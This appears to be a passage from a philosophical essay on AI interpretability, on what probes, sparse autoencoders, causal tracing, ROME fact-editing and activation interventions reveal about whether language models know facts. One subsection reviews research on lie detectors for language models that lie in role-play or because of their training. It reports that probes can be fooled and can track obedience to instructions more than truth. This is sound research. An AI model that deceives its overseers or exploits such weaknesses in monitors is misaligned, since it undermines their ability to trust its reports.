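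Results from the board game Othello suggest that such models may instead learn to distinguish boards partly by which moves are legal next. A transformer trained on game records chose a legal move 99.9% of the time. But when Vafa and colleagues trained it on new tasks, it was worse at distinguishing boards that allowed the same next moves (0.46, where 1 is perfect) than boards that allowed different ones (0.63). It was originally trained to predict moves, and boards with the same legal moves are partly interchangeable for that purpose.

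A smaller test with three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, shows why competence is hard to judge from a failure. Each model received a planet's positions and ten force values, and had to fill in the remaining forces. Most results were poor. But Newton's law had presumably appeared many times in the models' training data, and the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces. A different prompt might have produced much better answers.

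The orbit results give an instrumentalist good reason to say the transformer can predict planetary positions but doesn't know Newton's law of gravity. They are weaker evidence about its internal states. In the main simulations, the planets didn't attract one another, so each followed an ellipse and the model could predict its path without calculating a force. The model may therefore have had no internal state that represented force, or it may have had one that the later training failed to connect to the new outputs. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes the result as a failure of gravitational forces to emerge in the model's internal representations, but Vafa and colleagues tested only the model's behaviour after further training.

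## Evidence from decoding internal states

A model's predictions of orbits don't reveal whether it represents force internally, but researchers can look for such a representation by training a probe on the model's activations. If the probe succeeds, an observer can recover force from those activations. The realist reading also requires that the network use this information, which a probe can't establish.

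### How a linear probe works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a layer of the landmark network carries the city each landmark is in. They run prompts about many landmarks through the network and record the layer's activations at the last token, because by then the attention layers have brought in information from the whole prompt. They label each record "Paris" or "Berlin", set some landmarks aside for testing, and fit a simple classifier to the others. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a standard one. It subtracts the average training activations $\mu$ from the activations $h$, multiplies the result by a list of weights $w$, and converts the total into a probability:

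$$p(\text{Paris}) = \sigma\big(w\cdot(h-\mu)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

In an invented example, a layer has two units, the four training records average (2, 2), and training has produced the weights $w=(2,0)$.

| Landmark | Activations | Minus the average | Total | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louvre (training) | (4, 1) | (2, −1) | 4 | 0.98 |
| Sacré Coeur (training) | (3, 3) | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.88 |
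| Brandenburg Gate (training) | (1, 3) | (−1, 1) | −2 | 0.12 |
| Reichstag (training) | (0, 1) | (−2, −1) | −4 | 0.02 |
| Eiffel Tower (test) | (3.5, 1.5) | (1.5, −0.5) | 3 | 0.95 |
| Berlin TV Tower (test) | (1.5, 2) | (−0.5, 0) | −1 | 0.27 |

The probe predicts the correct city for both test landmarks, neither of which was in its training set. This matters because if the training set had included the Eiffel Tower, the probe could have learned from the label that this pattern of activations goes with "Paris", and the fact would have come from the researchers rather than the network. Even with new landmarks, the probe might be detecting something that correlates with the city, such as whether the landmark's name sounds French.

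The probe uses only the activations, so its results would be the same whatever the network did with them next. The next layer might multiply the first unit's activation by 3, or by 0, in which case that unit would have no effect on the answer.

### Checking what the probe has learned for itself

A powerful enough probe can learn almost any task from activations that preserve the words of the prompt. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that should identify parts of speech from grammar but instead learns that the word "walk" goes with the label "verb".

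Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. They trained probes to assign 45 part-of-speech labels using activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same probes to predict those labels. A probe can learn random labels only by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

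| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

On the real labels alone, the larger probe looks very slightly better, but it is so good at memorising that its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo. The control also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers. The linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on the first layer than on the second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second, perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words.

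*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task may be trivial and unlike natural language, since a program could solve it by looking up each word's label. High selectivity therefore indicates that a probe has not simply memorised the words, but it doesn't rule out that the probe learned some of the grammar for itself. Researchers still use the method, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents it as a baseline for probes.

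### Information that a given reader can use

Even if a probe measures how much information a network has about a landmark's city, the result is of limited interest under the standard measure of information, due to Claude Shannon. The words "Eiffel Tower" already determine the city, and processing an input can't increase the Shannon information it carries about something else. The activations therefore can't contain more information about the city than the prompt does, though training can make that information easier to extract.

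Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, developed a measure that reflects this. An encrypted message contains as much Shannon information about an enemy's plans as the decrypted text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decipher it. For any ordinary reader, only the decrypted text is informative. Xu and colleagues therefore define usable information relative to a set $\mathcal V$ of methods that the reader is able to use:

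$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

$H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the lowest average error, in bits, that any method in $\mathcal V$ can achieve when predicting $Y$ without $X$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$ is the lowest that any method in $\mathcal V$ can achieve given $X$.

For example, suppose that two units are either 1 or −1, all four combinations are equally common, and the landmark is in Paris exactly when the units match. Together the units carry one bit of Shannon information about whether the landmark is in Paris. A linear probe can't use any of it, because neither unit alone predicts the city and no weighted sum of the two separates (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A probe that can multiply the units classifies every case correctly. If the network's next layer multiplies them, a linear probe on that layer will succeed too. In this sense,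 as Xu and colleagues put it, computation can create usable information.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the same theory to compare networks and notes that total information may be high even when usable information is low. A linear probe's failure to decode a fact from a network's internal states is therefore weak evidence that the fact is absent from them.

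In the theory's terms, researchers who train linear probes take $\mathcal V$ to be the set of linear probes, so a successful probe shows that the information is usable by linear probes. It leaves open whether the network's later layers, whose weights are fixed, extract that information too. Each unit in those layers begins by computing a weighted sum, so the layers could easily extract it with the right weights, but training may never have given them those weights.

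### How Gekhman and colleagues measure hidden knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe that ranked correct answers above wrong ones more often than any method they tried that used only the model's output probabilities. One of their questions was which company made the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. The question had two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct answer and a wrong one.

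| Scoring method | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Probability of producing the answer | 3 of 8 |
| The same, adjusted for the answer's length | 2 of 8 |
| Probability of "True" when asked whether the answer is correct | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | 8 of 8 |

The information about the right answer almost certainly came from the model rather than the probe. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on about 2,000 questions and made sure that these didn't reveal the answers to the test questions. They also used relations that are hard to guess, such as who someone married or who wrote a book. Ranking many answers to one question is also better evidence than judging single statements. Gekhman and colleagues point out that a probe could do well on single statements by detecting the model's uncertainty, and that a model that represents an answer as wrong may still lack the right one.

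The evidence that this knowledge is hidden is weaker. The paper's definition of hidden knowledge compares the probe with every possible method based on outputs, but the experiment included only three. Asking the model to check an answer worked better than the other two for every model and every type of question, and it is the reason the probe's advantage was only 14% for Llama. A better prompt might narrow the gap further, and models that reason before answering do recover some facts that they otherwise can't produce. The probe also had labelled examples, which the output-based methods did not. The results show that the activations contained more information than these three methods extracted, but they don't show that the knowledge could never have appeared in the model's answers.

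### What a truth probe tracks

Many researchers have trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones, hoping to learn what a model believes. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tried to improve their probes' accuracy on sentences containing "not" by adding the original versions of the test statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. The probes still classified only 53–60% of negated facts correctly.

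They blame the data, in which truth coincides with other properties. Researchers can label only statements whose truth nobody seriously disputes. A probe that detects what the scientific community accepts would therefore score well on those statements but mislead people on disputed questions, where they most want to know what a model believes.

Contrast-consistent search, a method from Burns and colleagues, avoids labels. It pairs each statement $x^+$ with its negation $x^-$ and trains a probe $p$ to make the following loss as small as possible:

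$$\big(1-p(x^+)-p(x^-)\big)^2+\min\{p(x^+),p(x^-)\}^2$$

The probe achieves a low loss if the probabilities it gives a statement and its negation add up to 1 and one of them is close to 0. But a probe can achieve a loss of exactly 0 without tracking truth, by giving 1 to every statement without "not" and 0 to every statement with it. Burns and colleagues adjusted the activations to prevent this. When Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the method, their probes mostly detected "not" anyway, and their accuracy was 50–57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score.

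### Probes that pass more of the tests

Later work explains the trouble with negation. Bürger and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a statement's activations depend on truth in two ways:

$$h=\mu+\tau\,t_G+\tau p\,t_P$$

Here $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for statements without "not" and −1 for statements with it. The direction $t_G$ marks truth in general, while $t_P$ marks truth in a way that reverses under negation. Among statements without "not", true and false ones differ along $t_G+t_P$, so suppose a probe trained on them points that way. Negated statements differ along $t_G-t_P$, and the probe separates them by an amount proportional to

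$$(t_G+t_P)\cdot(t_G-t_P)=\lVert t_G\rVert^2-\lVert t_P\rVert^2$$

If $t_P$ is longer, the result is negative and the probe gets negated statements systematically backwards.

Poulis and colleagues observed this in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and $t_G$ for about 10%. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" classified true negated sentences as false and false ones as true. By the middle layers $t_G$ dominated, and the same kind of probe handled negation well. Depth can't be the whole explanation for Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because they probed the last layers of an older model.

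Truth probes can also fail when the type of statement or the context changes. Poulis and colleagues score probes by how often they rank a true statement above a false one, so 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country scored 0.57 on statements about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82, so the information was there, but in a different direction. For simple facts, putting "Is the following correct?" before the statement also rotated the truth direction by almost 90 degrees. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) likewise found that truth directions are sensitive to context. We should expect some sensitivity from a believer, who changes her mind when she hears new evidence, but asking whether a statement is correct gives no evidence about whether it is true.

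*Social Priors* (2026) reports the best result so far for a single direction. Researchers found a truth direction in Qwen3-32B and applied it unchanged, as a probe, to versions of the model that had each learned to accept one description of a world and reject three others. When they negated the claims, the score of the accepted description fell and the scores of the rejected ones rose in all 12 cases they could test. Since different versions had learned different things, the probe was tracking what each had learned rather than what is true, as a probe for belief should.

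Role-play provides a harder test. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer questions as 15 characters who deny established facts, such as a dogmatic Ptolemaic astronomer. They also placed the true and false answers after the same instructions, so that probes could not succeed just by detecting the character's instructions. One earlier probe's score fell from 0.90 to 0.33 on Llama 3.3. Other tests suggested that the earlier probes had apparently been tracking obedience to instructions more than truth. In one, the model was told to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. Almost every earlier probe scored "[11]", which is false but follows the formatting instruction, higher than "(13)", which is true but does not.

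Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on additional examples in which obeying the instructions meant giving a wrong answer. It scored 0.98 on the role-play test, even with identical instructions, and passed all three of their tests for properties that coincide with truth. This partly answers Levinstein and Herrmann, who doubted that researchers could remove enough of these properties from the data. However, an earlier probe on Gemma 4 passed the same three tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.17 on role-play, so other misleading properties probably remain.

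The evidence is weaker for models that lie because of their training. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested detectors on 13 models whose written reasoning revealed beliefs opposite to what they said. The probes had worked better on more capable models when the prompt asked for lies, but they did much worse on these 13. A judge that read the models' reasoning did best, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

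### Features that nobody labelled in advance

To train a probe, researchers have to decide what to look for. Sparse autoencoders let them find features first and label them afterwards. The autoencoder turns a list of activations $h$ into a much longer list $f$, in which most entries are 0, and then tries to rebuild $h$ from it:

$$f=\max(0,\,W_1h+b_1),\qquad \hat h=W_2f+b_2$$

Training minimises

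$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations, and the second penalises using many features at once. A prompt about the Eiffel Tower might be represented as 5 units of feature 812, 2 units of feature 30,417 and almost nothing else. Researchers then read the texts that make feature 812 most active and label it "Eiffel Tower" if all of those texts are about the tower.

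*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet as its main example. The feature responds to indirect descriptions such as "the coloured bridge in SF", to mentions of the bridge in other languages and to pictures of it. The Golden Gate Bridge activates it more strongly than anything else does, so it is not a feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general.

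A feature like this suggests that the model has something like a concept of the bridge, but having that concept is not the same as knowing that the bridge is in San Francisco. Beckmann and Queloz treat knowledge of facts as a further level of understanding, which consists in connections between features. Finding separate features for the Eiffel Tower and Paris would therefore not show whether the model connects the two, or connects the tower with Lyon instead.

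Beckmann and Queloz also list reasons to doubt that these features are the model's own. Some features don't generalise beyond the autoencoder's training data. A feature may split into several narrower ones, or a narrow feature may absorb part of a broader one. For instance, a feature for landmarks in Paris might stay inactive for the Eiffel Tower because the tower has its own feature. People may also misinterpret the texts they inspect.

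A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if its features look interpretable, that must be due to the text or the autoencoder used to find them. In 2025, Heap and colleagues found that features from random and trained transformers were about equally interpretable. Beckmann and Queloz cite this work for the concern that some features are statistical artifacts. The result means that a plausible label is poor evidence that a model has learned a concept. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is stronger evidence, because it responds to the bridge in several languages and in pictures, which is hard to explain without training.

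Autoencoders can also be compared with simpler methods. An autoencoder's features are calculated from the activations, so they can't contain Shannon information that the activations lack. When researchers can already label a property, the features help only if they make it easier to read than an ordinary linear probe does. When researchers don't know what to look for, the simplest alternative is to examine the network's own neurons. If most neurons have one main function, as Cammarata argues, autoencoders have a smaller advantage than they seemed to have in 2024.

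### A feature that is readable but idle

Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, because he buys shares according to his own predictions.

Suppose the next layer of the landmark network multiplies the first unit by 0, and the network gets its answers from other units. The probe can still read the city from the first unit. A realist would say that this unit carries information about the city but is not part of what makes it true that the network knows where the tower is. The unit fails Harding's use condition. Williams and colleagues count something as a feature only if the network exploits it in carrying out some task, so the unit isn't a feature by their definition either. The other units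 may still give the network tacit knowledge of the tower's location.

But a state that plays no part in one task may matter in another, so a realist should be careful about calling it idle. In a full-sized model, a pattern that encodes the tower's country could make no difference when someone asks which city the tower is in, but be essential when someone asks which currency to bring.

An instrumentalist has no reason to mention the idle unit when describing what the network knows, since the network could do the same things without it. That changes if someone connects the probe to the output. Gekhman and colleagues had each model produce 1,000 answers to a question and let the probe choose among them, which raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. An instrumentalist can therefore credit the model and probe together with more knowledge. A realist can too, because what the probe reads now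 helps cause the answer.

Neither realists nor instrumentalists count a feature the network doesn't use as knowledge that the network has on its own. They disagree about a network that answers well even though no probe finds the relevant fact in its activations. An instrumentalist can still say that the network knows the fact. A realist has to either suppose that the network holds the fact in a form the probes couldn't read or decline to say that the network knows it.

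## Evidence from changing internal states

A probe can read a landmark's city from a unit that has no effect on the network's answer. To find out which internal states do affect answers, researchers change the states and see which answers change. Evans and Davies's account predicts that if one component carries the location of the Eiffel Tower, changing that component will change every answer that depends on the tower's location and no others.

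Half of this prediction is easy to meet. Scrambling the tower's name as it enters the network would change every answer about the tower's location, but also every answer about its height. Researchers therefore measure both generalisation (whether reworded prompts get the new answer) and specificity (whether other answers stay the same). Budding notes that a network that met Davies's condition for all its inputs would score 100% on both.

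### Tracing a fact through the network

The best-known experiments of this kind are those of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, which completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". To find out which internal states matter for such an answer, they ran the model three times, a method they call causal tracing:

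1. They ran the prompt normally and recorded all the activations.
2. They ran it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so that the model lost track of which landmark the prompt was about.
3. They repeated the noisy run but restored the recorded activations at one token in one layer.

The effect of the restored state is the amount of probability it brings back:

$$\text{effect}=P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle})-P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Seattle})$$

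Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Such a strong effect at this position in the middle of the network was unexpected. States near the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce its answer there.

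Most of that effect came from the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each token separately. At the end of the name, the MLP layers' contribution peaked at 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for the attention layers. When Meng and colleagues held the MLP layers at their noisy values, restoring the lowest layers no longer helped. It still helped when they held the attention layers at their noisy values instead. They concluded that the middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and output properties the model has memorised about it, which attention then carries to the end of the prompt.

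Tracing is better evidence than a probe that the model uses a state, because restoring an unused state could not bring the answer back. But each trace follows one prompt, so it doesn't show whether the model would use the same state if the question were worded differently.

### Rewriting a fact

Meng and colleagues then tried to replace facts by changing the weights of a single MLP layer. They treated the layer's second weight matrix $W$ as a memory that stores values under keys. A key $k$ is the pattern of activations that the layer computes at the end of a subject's name, such as "Space Needle", and the value is the output $Wk$, which carries the information the model retrieves about the subject.

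To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, they needed a key $k_*$ for the Space Needle and a new value $v_*$. They computed the key by averaging over 50 short random texts that ended with the name. They found the value by searching for an output that made the model answer "Paris", while changing its completions of "The Space Needle is a" as little as possible. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), then replaces $W$ with

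$$\hat W=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

where $C$ is a matrix, estimated from Wikipedia text, that records which keys commonly occur. The change has rank one because it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. It guarantees that $\hat Wk_*=v_*$ and disturbs the other stored values as little as possible.

The formula also determines what happens to any other key $k$:

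$$\hat Wk-Wk=\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}\,(v_*-Wk_*)$$

The fraction measures how much $k$ overlaps with the edited key. Suppose $C$ is the identity matrix and the Space Needle's key is (1, 0). A landmark with the key (0, 1) keeps its old value, while one with the key (0.6, 0.8) receives 60% of the change. The edit should therefore carry over to any wording that produces nearly the same key, and damage facts about subjects with similar keys.

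To test this, Meng and colleagues compiled 21,919 false statements, such as "The Louvre is in Rome." For each statement, they gathered rewordings and similar subjects for which the original answer is true, such as other landmarks in Paris. The scores below are the percentages of cases in which the model gave the desired answer a higher probability than the alternative.

| Prompts and desired answer | GPT-2 XL before | GPT-2 XL after | GPT-J before | GPT-J after |
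|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited statement: the new answer | 22.2 | 100.0 | 16.3 | 99.9 |
| Rewordings: the new answer | 24.7 | 96.4 | 18.6 | 99.1 |
| Similar subjects: the true answer | 78.1 | 75.4 | 83.0 | 78.9 |

The edit lowered the model's score for similar subjects by only 2.7 points, from 78.1 to 75.4. Ordinary further training did far worse. On GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, it achieved 96.6 on rewordings but only 10.3 on similar subjects, because it made the model give the new answer almost everywhere.

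The edits also affected text that nobody had tested for in advance. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had collaborated with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister. It still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy.

Two results count against the idea that the edits isolated a single component for each fact. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the edited statement but by only 62.7 on rewordings, so the wording still mattered. The edits also worked in only one direction. Changing where the model places the Space Needle doesn't change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a separate edit. People would normally call this one fact, but by Davies's condition the model has either no tacit knowledge here or at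 least two pieces of it.

### Whether an edit reveals where a fact is stored

Meng and colleagues reported that edits worked best, on average, in the middle layers that tracing had identified. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether this held for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one in several layers. For many facts, tracing pointed to layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the usual editing range of 4–9. If a fact is stored where tracing points, an edit there should work better than an edit elsewhere.

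Tracing results barely predicted how well an edit would work. On average, the editing method ROME achieved 99% of the largest possible improvement in the new answer's probability at layer 6, and more than 96% at the other layers tested except the last. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing linked strongly to that layer (a correlation of −0.13), and in most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

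The last figure calls for caution because, when edits work almost perfectly nearly everywhere, little variation remains for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success, another dataset and another way of locating facts. They also tried erasing or strengthening a fact instead of replacing it. Tracing helped most when the editing task imitated it by using the same noisy input, but even then it explained only about 3% more of the variation.

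Information about a subject may build up over many layers, so that a strong enough change in one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, changing a network's output by editing one layer doesn't show that the information is stored in that layer.

"The fact is stored in layer 6" can therefore mean several things. It can mean that activations in layer 6 carry what the model needs for its answer, which researchers test by tracing, or that changing the weights there is enough to change the answer, which they test by editing. Most people would take it to mean that the unedited model gets the fact from those weights, which a successful edit doesn't establish. Researchers have largely stopped relying on tracing to choose which layer to edit. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026), which applies ROME to moral judgements, skips tracing and uses the software's default layer.

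A realist doesn't need to locate a mechanism exactly, since Davies allows it to extend over many layers. The more serious problem is that a successful edit is evidence about the edited model. If an edit changes the Space Needle's location to Paris and the model then answers "Paris" to every rewording of the question, the inserted value is a common cause of those answers. The original answer, "Seattle", could still have come from several separate mechanisms, all of which the new value overrides. The experiments do show that, in the original network, different wordings lead to similar keys in the edited layer and later layers process its output in similar ways. This meets much, but not all, of what a causal common factor requires.

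Inserted facts also differ from learned ones in the weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) identifies the edited layer from the rank-one change that ROME makes, and the edited relation, such as a landmark's city, from the altered matrix. Shone and Dunlap's experiments with neurons suggest that learned facts are more spread out.

### Side effects and implied facts

Someone who learns that the Eiffel Tower has moved to Rome should also change her mind about which language visitors will need, but not about which currency they will need or how tall the tower is. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested whether edited models do the same. They counted only successful edits and questions for which the model had known the relevant facts beforehand. One of their edits gives the musician Prince a new brother,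 Nicholas Carminowe. The table lists ROME's average scores on GPT-2 XL over all their edits.

| What the edited model should do | Example | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Keep other facts about the subject | Prince still has the same mother | 37.6% |
| Draw logical consequences | Prince is Carminowe's brother | 26.5% |
| Combine the new fact with facts about the new answer | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | 37.9% |
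| Apply the new fact when the prompt only describes the subject | Carminowe is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 37.7% |

The first row counts most against Davies's condition. Meng and colleagues had tested ROME's specificity on similar subjects, and it did well. Cohen and colleagues asked about other properties of the same subject, and the edited model no longer gave most of the answers it had previously got right. ROME's design helps explain this. It averages the key over many texts so that the edit takes effect whenever the name appears, and the new value replaces everything the layer used to output for that name. When ROME searches for that value, it tries to preserve only the model's completions of "Prince is a". The edited component is therefore closer to a component for the subject Prince than to one for the fact about his siblings.

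The poor results for implied facts are harder to interpret. A model may store "visitors to the Eiffel Tower speak French" separately from the tower's location, just as a person can remember both without deriving one from the other. In that case, an unchanged implied fact wouldn't show that the edit had failed to change the location. But in at least 68% of the failures that Cohen and colleagues examined, the model gave a new wrong answer, produced unrelated text or declined to answer, rather than repeating the old fact.

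An inability to reason about the new facts does not fully explain the models' failures, because a model could often draw the right conclusions from a fact in its prompt that it failed to draw from the same fact in its edited weights. When Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and began the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact, a LLaMA model with seven billion weights scored on average 29 points higher than it did with ROME. Some of that gain may come from copying words out of the prompt, but questions that combine the new fact with others require more than copying.

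Larger models handled implied facts better, so these scores probably understate what the same methods would achieve on today's models. Two years later, *ChainEdit* (2025) still described logical consequences as the most challenging kind of implied fact. It also cited Wang and colleagues' finding that edits are more likely to disturb facts with similar embeddings, much as the formula for overlapping keys suggests.

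Even an instrumentalist should therefore credit such an edited model only with the answer to a particular question.

### Changing a disc on an Othello board

In a ROME edit, researchers choose the output they want and search for a change that produces it. In experiments on the board game Othello, researchers instead change an internal state and let the model compute the consequences. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, and trapped discs change colour. Changing the colour of a single disc can therefore make some moves legal and others illegal.

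Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million random games of Othello, written as lists of moves. The model never saw a board or the rules, but its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. When they removed all games starting with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the error rate on games with that opening was still only 0.02%, so the model hadn't just memorised the games.

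They then trained non-linear probes to predict the state of each square from the activations, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. To test whether the model used this information, they adjusted the activations until a probe's output indicated that one disc had changed colour. They compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both illegal moves it included and legal moves it left out. The average number of errors was 2.68 without the adjustment and 0.12 with it. For boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

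The results for impossible boards are especially strong evidence, because the model can't have learned from its training games which moves go with those positions. The researchers also chose each change to the model's internal state only to alter the probe's reading of one square, without specifying which moves the model should predict.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler description of the same states. Linear probes for "black" and "white" had been only about 75% accurate, but linear probes for "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, reached 99.6%. Adding a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations flipped a disc and reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction removed a disc and reduced the average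 from 2.73 to 0.02. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later extended the decoding results to larger designs in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that the models learned very similar features of the board.

Even this small model showed redundancy. When Li and colleagues flipped a disc in one layer, the next layer flipped it back, apparently using information from earlier moves that they hadn't altered. They therefore had to repeat the change in every later layer. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game onwards, the model often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. This suggests that it also had a simpler way to find legal moves, perhaps based on which squares were still empty. Yet flipping a disc after move 30 still changed the predictions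 correctly, with 0.112 errors on average, so the model was still using its representation of the board as well.

These experiments come close to the result Davies's account predicts. The state for one square helps determine many different moves, and changing it alters the moves that depend on that square and few other moves. Vafa and colleagues' finding that such models partly confuse boards with the same legal moves doesn't contradict this, because it concerned how the models learned new tasks. A model can use the state of each square to predict moves without using it for other tasks.

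### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked for a similar intermediate step in a commercial language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model could have first identified the state as Texas, or it could have relied on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

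The researchers first built a replacement model, in which 30 million features that people can often interpret replace the neurons of the MLP layers. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of which features influenced which others and grouped those with related meanings. In the graph for the Dallas prompt, the "Dallas" group activated a "Texas" group, which combined with a group for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also had a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

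A graph of the replacement model may not match how the original works, so the researchers tested it by changing activations in Claude itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for capitals left the "Texas" features largely intact, and suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model produce words that weren't capitals.

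In the most informative experiment, Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features that represented California. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". As in the Othello experiments, changing an intermediate step changed the model's output accordingly. The result also suggests that later steps use the representation of the state in the same way whether the prompt mentions Dallas or Oakland, as one would expect of a component shared by many prompts.

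For the landmark network, this would be evidence for the rules by country over the rules by landmark. But one prompt and a few swaps don't establish a causal common factor for all questions about Texas. That would require repeating the experiment on prompts about Houston and El Paso, and on questions about governors and area codes as well as capitals. When Lindsey and colleagues inserted features for places that weren't US states, they sometimes had to insert them at much greater strength to change the answer. They also say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are the successful ones.

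The shortcut doesn't count against tacit knowledge, because Davies requires only that a component help cause the answer. But it makes negative results hard to interpret. If researchers had removed the "Texas" features and the model had still answered "Austin" by the direct route, they might have concluded that the features did nothing.

### Levers and content

An instrumentalist can accept all of these results and reply that they show only how to control a network's output, not what the network represents. Researchers have found places in the network where an intervention changes the output in a useful way, and they name each place after its effect. Turning a steering wheel to the left makes a car go left even though the wheel doesn't represent the road.

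Some interventions strongly support this reply. Beckmann and Queloz recount that when Anthropic amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model brought almost every conversation back to the bridge. It named the bridge when someone asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's. The feature clearly affected what the model said, but making a model talk about the bridge regardless of the question is no evidence that the feature encodes a fact about it. The same doubt applies to ROME, because it searches for whatever value will make the model give the chosen answer, and it succeeds in almost any layer.

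The reply is weaker against the Othello and Dallas experiments. An intervention that only made the model say "Sacramento" would do so whatever the question was, whereas the "California" features changed the answer to "Sacramento" in a prompt that asked for a capital. In Othello, flipping one disc in the model's internal board changed its predicted moves as the rules require, even on boards that legal play could not produce. The best explanation is that later parts of the network use these internal states as information about which US state or which disc is at issue. This fits Harding's requirement that the model use the information, and it gives realists evidence that neither behaviour nor probes could provide.

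Egan could still accept the mechanism and treat "California" as the theorist's gloss. The experiments also do not show whether the features represent California itself or only the way people write about it. An intervention can also give misleading results by putting a network into a condition it would never reach by itself. But an instrumentalist who wants to predict how a network will respond to editing now has a practical reason to consider its internal organisation.

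## Evidence from learning and forgetting

Evans and Davies looked for evidence of shared states in how people acquire, lose and revise what they know. Researchers can collect all three kinds of evidence from neural networks and can control exactly what text a network receives.
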